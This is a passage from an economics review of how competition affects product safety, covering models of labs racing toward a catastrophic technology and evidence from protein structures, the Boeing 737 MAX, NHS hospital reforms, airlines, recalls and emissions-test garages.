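The effect of removing the prize depends on whether labs already count all the danger they add. In the ordinary race, where they don't, removing it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If labs do count all that danger, removing the prize cuts the chance from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that same improvement. Gan averages the two shares to get 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, so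 the shared danger explains more of the gap between racing and a common rule than the prize does.

These numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure it. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the prize's pull to produce that result. The effect of adding labs also depends on the assumption that total danger at a given speed doesn't change with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in Gan's examples, which go up to five labs.

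Gan's model has no measure of how alike the labs' products are. The closest thing it has is how strongly a head start affects a lab's chance of winning. Halving this effect cuts research from 50% to 8% of computing power and the chance of catastrophe to 49%, while doubling it pushes research to its maximum. Making the products more alike could strengthen or weaken this effect. If customers can switch easily, a slightly better model may quickly win most of them, which makes a lead valuable, but the lead is short-lived if they leave just as quickly when a rival catches up.

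The models also differ on what happens if a single firm slows down. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that can convincingly commit to a safer pace should lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, slight restraint by one of three labs has that effect only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. With the prize at exactly three times, a lab that cuts its research almost to zero causes the others to slow from 50% to 35%, which achieves only 27% of what a common rule would.

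Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether two profit-seeking firms could keep each other to a safe pace without any rule. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance its technology. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits permanently. Each firm can race, pause, or pace, which means keeping its technology level with safety knowledge.

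Their model includes something close to substitutability, which is how much a rival's progress reduces a firm's own profit. Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's profit by 20%, the same progress by its rival lowers it by 10%, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. If that risk is below 5% a year, the two firms can't sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 10%, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

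If a rival's progress lowers profit by 15% instead of 10%, pacing becomes possible at any risk above 2.5%. The 10% limit does not change. Closer substitutes therefore make restraint easier to sustain here, unlike in the cooker maker's case. The two firms give up little by slowing together when each firm's progress mostly cancels the other's. A firm that speeds up alone also loses more when its rival responds. But racing remains possible over most of the same range, so the firms may not cooperate even when they could.

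Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms see each other's progress only when a product comes out, one can build a lead before the other reacts. With a disaster risk of 7.5% a year and a high discount rate of 30%, the firms in the example can, by the formulas, sustain pacing if this lag in reacting is at most 2.7 years. With closer substitutes, the limit rises to 3.7 years. Above the 10% risk threshold, they can sustain pacing however long the lag.

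None of these three models includes customers who choose between products by taste or who leave a firm after an accident. Gan deliberately leaves customer services out of the labs' payoffs. The models describe in detail what a firm loses by delaying, but the only failure they consider hurts all firms equally, so a careful firm can't benefit when a careless one fails. This assumption is reasonable for a catastrophe that would end the industry, but it doesn't fit smaller failures, after which customers could punish the firm responsible.

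### Rushed work in structural biology

Evidence that races reduce quality is hard to find, because researchers rarely have an objective measure of how well a firm did its work. Structural biology is an exception. Scientists in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by firing X-rays at protein crystals, and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on its precision and its fit to the experimental data, and the scientists can't manipulate the scores.

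Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to study competition to publish first. Their model resembles the cooker example: more time improves a scientist's work but raises the risk that somebody else publishes before it is ready. The scientist should keep going as long as another month improves quality by at least

discount rate + g(w − l) / [Δ(2w − g(w − l))],

where g is the chance that a competitor is working on the same protein, w and l are the credit for coming first and second, and Δ is the greatest possible gap between their starting dates. Suppose the runner-up gets half the winner's credit and Δ is 12 months. If the chance of a competitor is 20%, the second term is 0.4% a month. If the chance is 80%, it is 2.1%, so the scientist stops much earlier.

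Important proteins should attract more competitors and therefore more hurried work. To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each of 20,434 structures, using only what was known about the protein beforehand. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Scientists outside the publicly funded consortia described below were about 60% more likely to face a race over the 90th-percentile proteins. These scientists also finished the structures of those proteins more than two months sooner, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

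Hill and Stein tested whether quality was lower for important proteins because they are harder to solve. Allowing for the size of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. A more convincing test compares other scientists with the consortia, whose mission was to map as many proteins as possible. The consortia published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to fear that a rival would publish first. The quality of their structures also fell for important proteins, but by much less. Hill and Stein treat the difference between the two groups as the effect of competition. They estimate that competition cut working time by more than four months and quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

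This is good evidence, although some of it is indirect. Structures that turned out to be in a race were finished sooner, but their quality was almost the same as that of other structures. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the threat of a competitor, and that whether a race actually occurred is a poor measure of that threat. In an early version of their survey, they asked 341 structural biologists to imagine that a competitor was either very likely or very unlikely. Those who imagined a likely competitor were less inclined to repeat their key experiment, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. The published survey covers more fields and finds that scientists who expect competition work faster and do fewer checks.

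Other scientists later redid many of the rushed protein structures and recovered most of the missing quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. Improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, so it would have been cheaper to do it carefully the first time. Flawed structures can at least be replaced, whereas fixing a faulty pressure cooker does not undo the injuries it has already caused.

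Two structures of the same protein are about as close as substitutes can be, so the study mainly shows what happens when more competitors pursue the same discovery. It can't show what would happen if their products became more alike. The field's history suggests that the number of competitors matters. In the 1970s, scientists who had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and others usually left them to finish the work. Hill and Stein report that this custom collapsed once the field became too large.

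### When being quick is the safe choice

Pressure to hurry can make customers safer, however, once a dangerous product is already in use. A software company that learns of a security flaw, for example, protects its customers by releasing a patch sooner.

In 2010 the economist Ashish Arora and colleagues studied flaws that affected several companies' software at once, which can happen when the companies use the same underlying code. They compared how long each company took to release a patch with how many of the other affected companies were its direct rivals. Companies patched sooner when more rivals shared the flaw, but also when more companies in unrelated markets did, so fear of losing customers to a rival can't be the whole explanation. Another company's patch may also draw attackers to the flaw, and it lets customers see how quickly that company fixed it.

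The result concerns the number of rivals, since the study did not vary how similar their products were. It also measures how quickly companies release patches, and a rushed patch can introduce new faults. Still, it is a counterexample to the idea that competing on speed always harms safety. But being able to patch later may tempt a company to launch sooner, because it lowers the expected cost of a failure.

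### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large single-aisle jets, and their models do much the same job. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines used less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on its existing 737 rather than develop an entirely new aircraft it had been considering, which would have taken years longer. It called the re-engined plane the 737 MAX.

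The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

A US House committee's final report, published in September 2020, found that great financial pressure from competition with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX, so it had a strong reason to play down anything new about the plane. In a simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with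 the regulator, its customers or their pilots.

The case fits the testing-time example only in part. Boeing took more than five years to develop and certify the MAX, and its own test had already shown the danger. More weeks of testing would not have helped, because Boeing was unwilling to act on the results. Time pressure did harm by leading Boeing to choose an old design and try to avoid extra training. The comparison is closer after the first crash. The US regulator estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

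Airlines' response to the grounding of the MAX only partly fits the idea that close substitutes make customers quick to leave. The Saudi airline Flyadeal dropped a planned MAX order in July 2019 and chose the Airbus A320neo, and airlines cancelled hundreds of other MAX orders, although the pandemic accounts for many of those. But in June 2019, with the MAX still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent to buy 200 of them. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, soon after US regulators had allowed the aircraft to fly again.

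Airlines had practical reasons to stay with Boeing. Airbus had sold its production slots years ahead, so an airline that switched would have faced a long wait for aircraft, and one that flew only 737s would also have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics. Boeing could also offer better prices to customers who stayed. The two aircraft were close substitutes for an airline choosing its first fleet, but much less so for one that already had a fleet.

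## What markets show when buyers bear the harm

In most of the models, competition harms safety most when firms can undercut each other's prices and customers can't judge how safe the product is. It does less harm, and can even improve safety, when an outside authority fixes the price or when customers can judge safety. England's hospitals have competed under both negotiated and fixed prices, so they are a good place to start.

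### When hospitals negotiated their prices

The National Health Service (NHS) pays for almost all hospital care in England out of taxes. In 1991 the government made public hospitals compete for contracts from local health authorities, which bought care in bulk for everyone in their area. The two sides bargained over price and quality. The authorities could easily see how long patients waited for treatment, but they knew much less about how many died. Hospitals' death rates were not public in any form until 1999 (Propper, Burgess and Green, 2000, *Does Competition between Hospitals Improve the Quality of Care?*).

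Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and quality*, studied how this market affected heart-attack patients. They compared hospitals facing more competition with those facing less, and used changes in government policy during the decade. Ministers promoted competition until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. More competition was associated with more heart-attack deaths and shorter waits. An earlier version of the paper measured competition by the hospitals within 30 minutes' drive. According to the University of Bristol's summary of that version, the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was at its height. Over the whole period, the extra deaths outnumbered the lives saved by better medical technology.

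The timing makes the result more convincing. Hospitals with many neighbours are mostly in cities, where patients may be sicker, but that difference would not grow and shrink with government policy. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals shortened waiting times, which buyers could see, by letting less visible aspects of quality get worse.

A heart attack is an emergency, so a hospital that neglected heart patients would have lost few of them to rivals. Care for which buyers did choose between hospitals may have improved, and according to the Bristol summary, overall quality could still have risen. It is also a little surprising that the effect was so large, because most experts on this period think the market never gave hospitals strong financial reasons to change.

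### When the government fixed the price

In 2006 the government tried again with different rules. General practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who refer patients to hospital, now had to offer a choice of four or five hospitals for planned treatment. The government set a price for each procedure, so hospitals could no longer compete on price. It paid hospitals according to how many patients they attracted, and published their waiting times and later their death and infection rates.

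Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011), in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*, followed about 420,000 heart-attack patients from 2002 to 2008. They measured competition mainly with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of hospitals' market shares, which is lower where there is more competition. Before 2006, death rates fell at the same pace in more and less competitive areas, but afterwards they fell faster where there was more competition. The decline was 0.39 percentage points a year faster in areas with four equal-sized hospitals than in areas with two, at a time when about 14% of patients died within 30 days. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the 2006 reform prevented about 300 heart-attack deaths a year.

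They also checked whether the link between hospital competition and deaths only reflected something else about cities. When they replaced hospital competition with competition between secondary schools, which is also greater in cities, the link disappeared.

*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals in 2003 and 2007 and reached a similar result. Hospitals in more competitive areas had higher death rates than other hospitals before the reform and lower ones afterwards. Where the concentration index was 10% lower, the heart-attack death rate was 2.46% lower after the reform, or about a third of a percentage point. Deaths from all causes fell by about 0.7% for the same difference in concentration. Patients went home slightly sooner, and spending did not rise.

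The immediate benefit was modest, because the index fell by less than 3% on average between the two years. Gaynor and colleagues value the lives saved at about £227 million, when the NHS budget was around £100 billion. They had only one year of post-reform data, so the full effect could be larger.

They also found evidence that patients respond to quality, which any such theory requires. Hospitals that had low heart-attack death rates in 2003 attracted more additional patients after the reform than hospitals with high ones. Few patients have the same operation twice, but Cooper and colleagues point out that a GP refers many patients with the same condition and can learn which hospitals treat them well. A GP's referrals are therefore somewhat like repeat purchases.

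The two periods fit the theory, since competition was associated with worse hidden quality when prices were negotiable and with better quality when they were fixed. But the second reform also made more information public and gave the choice to patients and their GPs instead of health authorities. Because it changed both conditions that matter in the models at once, the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from fixing the price.

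### The argument over heart attacks

The prime minister cited the work of Cooper and colleagues while his government was trying to pass a controversial bill to extend competition in the NHS, and the study drew fierce criticism. Pollock, Macfarlane and Greener argued that choice over hip and knee operations could not plausibly affect deaths from heart attacks. They quoted the government's adviser on heart disease, who had said that "patients can't choose where to have their heart attack". Fewer than half of patients remembered being offered a choice of hospital for planned treatment. Pollock and colleagues accused the researchers of searching through data until they found a small association, then treating it as cause and effect.

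Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues replied that competition for planned operations had improved how whole hospitals were run. Hospitals with more heart-attack deaths also had higher overall death rates and longer waits, and separate research had found fewer heart-attack deaths in better-managed hospitals. Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues thought a hospital would have plenty of reason to improve if 49% of its patients could go elsewhere. They had also measured competition in 13 ways and found similar results each time, which is evidence against the accusation that they had chosen a measure that happened to support their conclusion.

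The more damaging challenge came from a later study with better data. *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality* (Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues, 2018) followed patients aged 35 to 74 until early 2011 and covered three kinds of emergency. The table shows its estimates of how much the reform changed the chance of dying within 30 days at a hospital with average competition.

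| Emergency | Average death rate | Estimated change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fracture | 3.5% | −0.62 | −1.22 to −0.01 |
| Heart attack | 7.0% | −0.18 | −0.91 to +0.56 |
| Stroke | 16.6% | −0.16 | −1.12 to +0.79 |

Of the three results, only the one for hip fractures is statistically significant, and only barely, so the evidence is weak. The heart-attack estimate is small, but the range around it includes both a worthwhile benefit and some harm.

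Moscelli and colleagues traced the disagreement to two differences in method. They accounted for the type of heart attack, because death rates varied from 3.2% for some types to 9.8% for others. They also allowed the effects of age, illness and other characteristics to change after 2006, partly because hospitals may have recorded diagnoses differently once their income depended on them. Without these two adjustments, their results were closer to the earlier ones. Gaynor and colleagues' estimate for heart-attack deaths in hospital falls by more than half, and is no longer statistically significant, if they don't adjust for differences between hospitals' patients and staff.

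The three death rates were only weakly related. A hospital that was good at treating strokes was not much more likely to be good at treating heart attacks, which makes it harder to defend heart-attack deaths as a measure of the whole hospital. Mordoh (2011) had already noted in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures and Indentification Strategies* that researchers in this field often used a single measure of quality for fixed-price markets. Because theory predicted that competition would improve every service, they saw less need to check several.

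Planned treatment is a more direct test, because hospitals do compete for those patients, but the results conflict. Moscelli and colleagues cite evidence that competition slightly increased emergency readmissions after hip and knee replacements and led patients to report less benefit from the operations. But Gaynor, Propper and Seiler found in *Hospital competition and patient choice can improve healthcare quality* that the reform saved the lives of some heart-bypass patients. Competition at fixed prices seems not to have repeated the harm of the 1990s, but its benefits seem to have been smaller and less widespread than the first studies suggested.

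### When the fixed price is too low

Fixing the price removes the danger of undercutting, but the price must also exceed the cost of serving one more customer. Suppose a hospital receives $10,000 for each heart-attack patient. If treating one more patient costs $8,000, the hospital gains $2,000 and has a reason to attract patients with better quality. If treating one more patient costs $11,000, the hospital loses $1,000 and would rather the patient went elsewhere. In the second case, making it easier for patients to leave gives the hospital more reason to let quality slip.

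This may have happened in California. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals fixed prices. In 2000 the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that by the 1990s its heart-attack patients were less likely to die where hospitals faced more competition. Three years later Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town found that around Los Angeles, more competition for Medicare patients went with more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia, while more competition for privately insured patients, whose insurers negotiate prices, went with fewer. They argued that Medicare was paying Californian hospitals too little for these patients. Another study found that cuts in Medicare's payments led to more deaths, particularly in competitive markets.

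These results suggest that whether the price leaves the hospital a margin matters more than who sets it. They also limit what the NHS evidence can prove about fixed prices, because a government can set a price badly and leave it unchanged for years.

Research from other countries is mixed but leans towards a benefit. *The Impact of Hospital Competition on the Quality of Care in Europe* (Timofeyev, Goldenova and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 studies. Eight linked competition to better care, one linked it to worse care, three found no link and two had results that depended on the circumstances. This count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. An earlier review of research on US hospitals covered many kinds of strategies and outcomes. About half of the 143 relationships with competition that it examined were not significant, and the rest were split almost evenly between positive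 and negative.

A study of Germany found that after the country began publishing information on hospital quality in 2008, care for stroke patients improved more in competitive markets. This is what the models predict when buyers can see quality. A study of France found that breast-cancer patients were more likely to get newer procedures where hospitals competed more, but also that hospitals that treated more patients did better. If entry spreads the same patients over more hospitals, each hospital gets less practice, and some of the benefit of competition could be lost.

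### Airlines and the cost of thin margins

A federal board controlled US air fares until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, and the accident rate kept falling afterwards. Passengers can compare fares but can't inspect an engine, so some people had feared that price competition would lead to more crashes. The falling rate doesn't prove that price competition was harmless. Aircraft and training were improving and the government still regulated safety, so accidents might have fallen faster without deregulation.

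In 1990 the economist Nancy Rose looked at the margin more directly, using data on 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. The reputational condition predicts this, because an airline that earns little has little to lose. But an airline short of cash might put off maintenance even if it has a valuable reputation, and a badly run airline might both lose money and fly less safely. Rose measured profits, not how many rivals an airline had or how similar they were.

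Other researchers have had mixed results. In 1986 Devra Golbe found no clear link between profit and safety, while Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal reported in 2004 that airlines with better credit ratings had better safety records. One difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. If an airline makes 300,000 flights a year and each has a one in two million chance of a fatal accident, it can expect one every six or seven years. If it doubled the risk by neglecting maintenance, it could easily go another three years without an accident. Passengers have even less chance of noticing the increased risk than researchers who can combine the records of 35 airlines.

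### Quality that customers notice

Price competition looks much less harmful when customers notice poor quality straight away. In 2011 the economist David Matsa studied how often products were missing from US supermarket shelves, using records from the officials who collect prices for the inflation index. Shoppers can see this kind of poor quality, though it has nothing to do with safety.

Matsa found that shortages at large supermarket chains fell by about a third when Walmart opened nearby. Walmart's low prices must have put pressure on the other stores' margins, but they still put more effort into keeping their shelves full. A shopper who can't find any milk may go to Walmart next time. That shopper would not notice a fridge that was two degrees too warm, and Matsa's result gives no reason to think that competition would lead a store to fix it.

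In a companion study, Matsa found that supermarkets with heavy debts ran out of products more often. This finding is closer to Rose's result for airlines, since both suggest that firms under financial pressure cut spending on quality. The Walmart study examines the entry of one powerful competitor, so it can't show the effect of adding a fifth or tenth supermarket, and it doesn't measure how similar the stores were.

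Jin and Leslie studied restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles, which are closer to a measure of safety. Before diners could see the grades, hygiene was worse in areas that depend on tourists, who seldom come back. After restaurants began displaying their grades, those with an A took in over 5% more revenue.

But it is less clear that diners became safer. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, but in 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader retested that finding with better data and it did not hold. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades appeared, and that illness then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Hygiene scores did rise, but some inspectors may have become more generous when a single point could decide whether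 a restaurant kept its A. As with NHS waiting times, competition can improve the number that customers see without improving everything they care about.

This research shows what happens when customers learn more, which may affect firms as much as a change in competition does. None of it compares restaurants that have more rivals with those that have fewer, or restaurants whose menus are similar with those whose menus differ.

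### Markets in the laboratory

It is hard to find a market outside a laboratory where only the pricing rules change. In 2012 Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran published an experiment in which buyers decided whether to trust a seller, who could either honour that trust or keep the money. When sellers were anonymous, few buyers trusted them and few sellers honoured that trust. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, the gains from trade were four times as large, but only a third of what was possible. When buyers could also choose between sellers, the lack of trust and trustworthiness almost disappeared.

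This is much like Hörner's argument that reputation works best when a disappointed customer can go to another seller. Buyers needed very little information for reputation to work, but giving them every seller's full history made no difference when they couldn't choose between sellers.

In a second experiment, published in 2016, the same economists compared monopolies with two kinds of competitive market, one where they fixed the price and one where sellers set their own. Buyers did better under either kind of competition than under monopoly. But the market as a whole produced less value when sellers competed on price, because buyers focused on finding a low price and gave too little attention to sellers' records.

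Kranton also predicted that price competition would undermine quality, but the customers in her model think carefully about what a low price means. The buyers in the laboratory seem to have been distracted by low prices instead. If buyers outside the laboratory are often distracted in the same way, price competition could weaken the reward for a good record even when everyone can look the record up.

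Buyers in these experiments soon learned whether a seller had let them down. Many safety measures are closer to a harder case that Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter studied in 2011, with 936 participants. Their sellers knew what service customers needed, but customers often couldn't tell afterwards whether they had received the right one, as with a car repair. Letting sellers build a reputation made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but did not make the market more efficient unless sellers were liable for providing too little service.

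The experiments are strong evidence that pricing rules matter, because the researchers changed the rules deliberately. Their weakness is that participants played for small sums and nobody could get hurt. The experiments also compare monopoly with competition among a few sellers, and don't vary how similar the sellers' products are.

### What a recall costs the firm

All the arguments about reputation depend on how much a firm loses when customers find out. A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn, so the fall after a scandal is a rough estimate of the right-hand side of the reputational condition. The fall also includes the cost of repairs, fines and compensation, which must be subtracted to estimate the reputational loss.

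In 1985 Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported that US drug and car makers lost far more in market value after a recall than the recall itself cost. Their competitors lost value too. Three years later George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly corrected errors in the data on cars and found little sign of a loss. The penalty for a car recall may therefore be much smaller than the original study suggested. Car makers recall vehicles so often that customers may learn very little from one more recall.

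Even crashes do limited damage to an airline's value. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found in 1988 that US airlines' shares fell by about 1% on average after a serious accident, much less than the total harm. Suppose an airline worth $10 billion would lose 1% of its value, or $100 million, after a crash. If it saved money in a way that raised its annual chance of a crash by one percentage point, its expected loss would rise by only $1 million a year. Investors would have little reason to object if the saving were larger than that, unless regulators or courts added to the cost.

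The average doesn't distinguish crashes by fault, though. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found in 1989 that airlines lost value only after crashes that were their fault. The market can punish carelessness quite precisely if an investigation shows who was careless.

A company's accident can help or hurt its competitors. In 1998 Jean-Claude Bosch, Woodrow Eckard and Vijay Singal compared how other airlines' stock prices reacted to a crash, according to how many routes they had in common with the airline that crashed. The stocks of airlines with more routes in common did better than those of airlines with few, which suggests that some passengers switched to a rival while others flew less. Airlines that fly between the same cities are close substitutes, so this is rare evidence on where customers go after a scandal when products are alike. It supports the idea that similar rivals lower the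 fallback profit, but it doesn't show whether airlines with similar rivals take more care.

Customers don't always distinguish careful firms from careless ones. In 2007 US regulators recalled an unusually large number of toys, mostly because of lead. Seth Freedman, Melissa Kearney and Mara Lederman found that Christmas sales of toys for babies and small children fell by about 25% that year even for manufacturers that had not recalled anything. Parents seem to have assumed that similar toys carried similar risks. If customers avoid the whole category after a scandal, a careful firm gains fewer of its rival's customers, so its extra spending on safety brings a smaller return.

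### How slowly a reputation changes

Zhong (2018), in *Reputation of Quality in International Trade*, estimated what a good name is worth by matching US product recalls to monthly imports from 1990 to 2009. She treats a reputation as belonging to a country's exports of one product, such as Chinese toys, and defines it as the share of them that customers expect to be safe. Customers revise this expectation after each period, using the formula

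new reputation = w × old reputation + (1 − w) × (1 − units recalled ÷ (μ × units sold)),

where w is past sales as a share of all sales so far and μ is the chance that regulators recall an unsafe product.

Suppose a country has sold 90 million toys and customers think 98% of them are safe. It sells another 10 million, and regulators, who catch 90% of unsafe toys, recall 450,000. This implies that 95% of the new toys are safe, but they make up only a tenth of all the toys sold, so the country's reputation falls to 97.7%. If it had already sold 990 million toys, its reputation would barely move, from 98% to 97.97%.

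On average, a 1% better reputation raises market share by about 1.5%, almost the same effect as a 1% lower price. In the example, the smaller exporter would lose about half a percent of its market share, and the larger one about a tenth as much. A long record therefore protects a large exporter from the consequences of a bad year, much as the monopolist in Hörner's model can stop trying once customers are sure of it.

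Improving a reputation is just as slow. Zhong estimates that an average large exporter would need almost 36 years without a recall to improve its reputation by 10%. Few managers will invest in safety for a reward that far away. The effect also varies widely between products. Reputation matters a lot for toys and children's clothes, but customers seem to ignore it when they buy lamps.

These results depend on Zhong's model of how customers learn, in which a toy sold years ago counts as much as one sold last month. Real customers probably forget, so both scandals and improvements may matter more than the model suggests. Each factory also has less reason to protect a shared national reputation than it would have to protect its own if customers could tell factories apart.

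Zhong used the same model to estimate what buyers would lose if regulators caught half of unsafe products instead of 90%. For toys, the loss could reach $2.78 billion a year, while for most other products it would be under $1 million. Reputation and regulation complement each other here, because customers can only punish exporters for faults that someone finds.

### Counting rivals and measuring similarity

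Most research on hospitals measures competition by counting hospitals or adding up market shares within some distance. Neither method separates the effect of the number of rivals from the effect of how close they are. Entry on Salop's circle also changes both at once.

The 2006 reform is closer to a test of substitutability than the studies' titles suggest, because it made it easier for patients to replace one hospital with another while most hospitals stayed where they were. The researchers asked whether this mattered more where patients had more hospitals to choose from. If Cooper and colleagues are right, making hospitals closer substitutes improved care at fixed prices, and improved it more where there were more rivals. The benefit was limited to some kinds of patient if Moscelli and colleagues are right.

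None of these studies of hospitals, airlines, shops or laboratory markets found that entry first strengthens the incentive to be safe and then weakens it, but most of them could not have detected this pattern. Cooper and colleagues, for example, assume in their main estimates that each halving of concentration has the same effect, so a rise followed by a fall would appear as a single average. Moscelli and colleagues divided hospitals into three groups by how much competition they faced and got results similar to their main ones. That is some evidence against a sharp reversal, though three groups are too few to show much detail.

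The markets may also have had too few competitors to reach a turning point. Moscelli and colleagues counted an average of 12 hospital sites within 30 kilometres at the start of their study period and 18 at the end. But most patients used only a few, so the market was as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal-sized hospitals at the start and 3.5 at the end. In Bar-Isaac's main example, a firm that has become safe doesn't start cheating again until it has more than twenty rivals. Mordoh also found that researchers had neglected what happens when hospitals enter or leave the market, which is when a turning point would be easiest to see.

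## When outsiders are harmed or the whole industry is blamed

Diners, patients and air passengers all have a personal stake in the safety of what they buy. If a firm's carelessness harms other people instead, its customers may have no reason to leave, and some may prefer it. Reputation can also fail to reward safety when customers care about it but blame the whole industry for one firm's accident, because careful firms suffer along with the careless one.

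Suppose two dry cleaners stand at opposite ends of a street. A filter that costs $1 per load would stop fumes that do $4 of harm per load to the neighbours. One cleaner removes its filter, and everybody finds out. If its customers don't care about the neighbours, it has an advantage of $1 per load, whereas the noodle bar's dirty kitchen put it at a net disadvantage of $3 per meal. The cleaner then earns more in every later period than it did with the filter.

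In the line model, a cleaner that removes its filter while the other keeps its own earns an extra 1/3 + 1/(18t) dollars per customer in the market, where t is the mismatch cost. This is $0.35 when t is $4, $0.39 when t is $1 and $0.44 when t is $0.50. The gain is larger when the shops are more alike because the careless cleaner can pass on part of its saving in a lower price, which then wins more customers. The other cleaner will then want to remove its filter too. Once both have removed their filters, they earn the same profit as before, their customers pay $1 less, and the neighbours suffer $4 of harm per load.

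Customers who care only a little about the neighbours won't stop cleaners from removing the filter. Removing it puts a cleaner at a disadvantage only if customers count each dollar the neighbours lose as a loss of more than 25 cents to themselves. The petrol stations in Daughety and Reinganum's model are in much the same position, because their underground tanks matter to neighbours but hardly to drivers.

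### Garages that pass dirty cars

Some customers want the harmful version of a service. A driver whose car pollutes too much would like it to pass its emissions test anyway, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage does the test.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state licenses private garages to do the tests and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can compete by being lenient. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, or plug the equipment into a clean car of the same model.

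Leniency is profitable because the repair business is worth far more than the test. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needs $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year, and about half of what garages charge for this is gross profit. If one in ten owners whose cars failed took all that work elsewhere, the garage would lose an average of about $110 in gross profit a year for each failure. The state does punish cheating. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

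Each additional station within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) was associated with a pass rate 0.089 percentage points higher. Since only 7% of cars fail, that increase equals roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

Two findings suggest that competition for customers raised pass rates in crowded areas, rather than cleaner cars or mechanics teaching each other tricks. First, 442 of the stations tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates fell as the number of nearby stations rose. Second, the effect appeared only in cars that are easy to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing its code, but the car then needs some driving before its self-checks are ready again. The test allowed two unready checks on cars up to model year 2000, but only one on newer cars. Each nearby rival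 raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

This evidence concerns both the number of rivals and how easily customers can switch between them. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until about the sixth, with no sign that entry made stations stricter at first. Rivals made no difference to the treatment of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. The effect per rival also shrank as Bennett and colleagues counted rivals within a larger radius of each station, up to a mile. When the price is fixed, two garages on the same block are close substitutes for most drivers, and those are the garages that seem to push each other towards leniency.

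New stations responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised the pass rate of stations in their first year by 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established stations, although new stations with no rivals nearby were stricter than average. About three quarters of new stations closed within two years, and because the price was fixed, they couldn't attract customers with an opening discount. In Shapiro's model, a newcomer builds a reputation for quality by selling a good product at a loss, but a new station in a crowded area may have to build a reputation for leniency instead.

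The overall effect is small. Roughly 2 million tests ended in failure over the four years, and Bennett and colleagues estimate that another 39,000 would have if no station had had a rival within two blocks. Earlier researchers, working mostly with an older test that was easier to fake, estimated that garages wrongly passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, so most leniency must have other causes, including rivals more than two blocks away. Still, the dirtiest 5% of cars produce about half of all emissions, so wrongly passing 39,000 of them could do a lot of damage. Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't be certain nearby rivals caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

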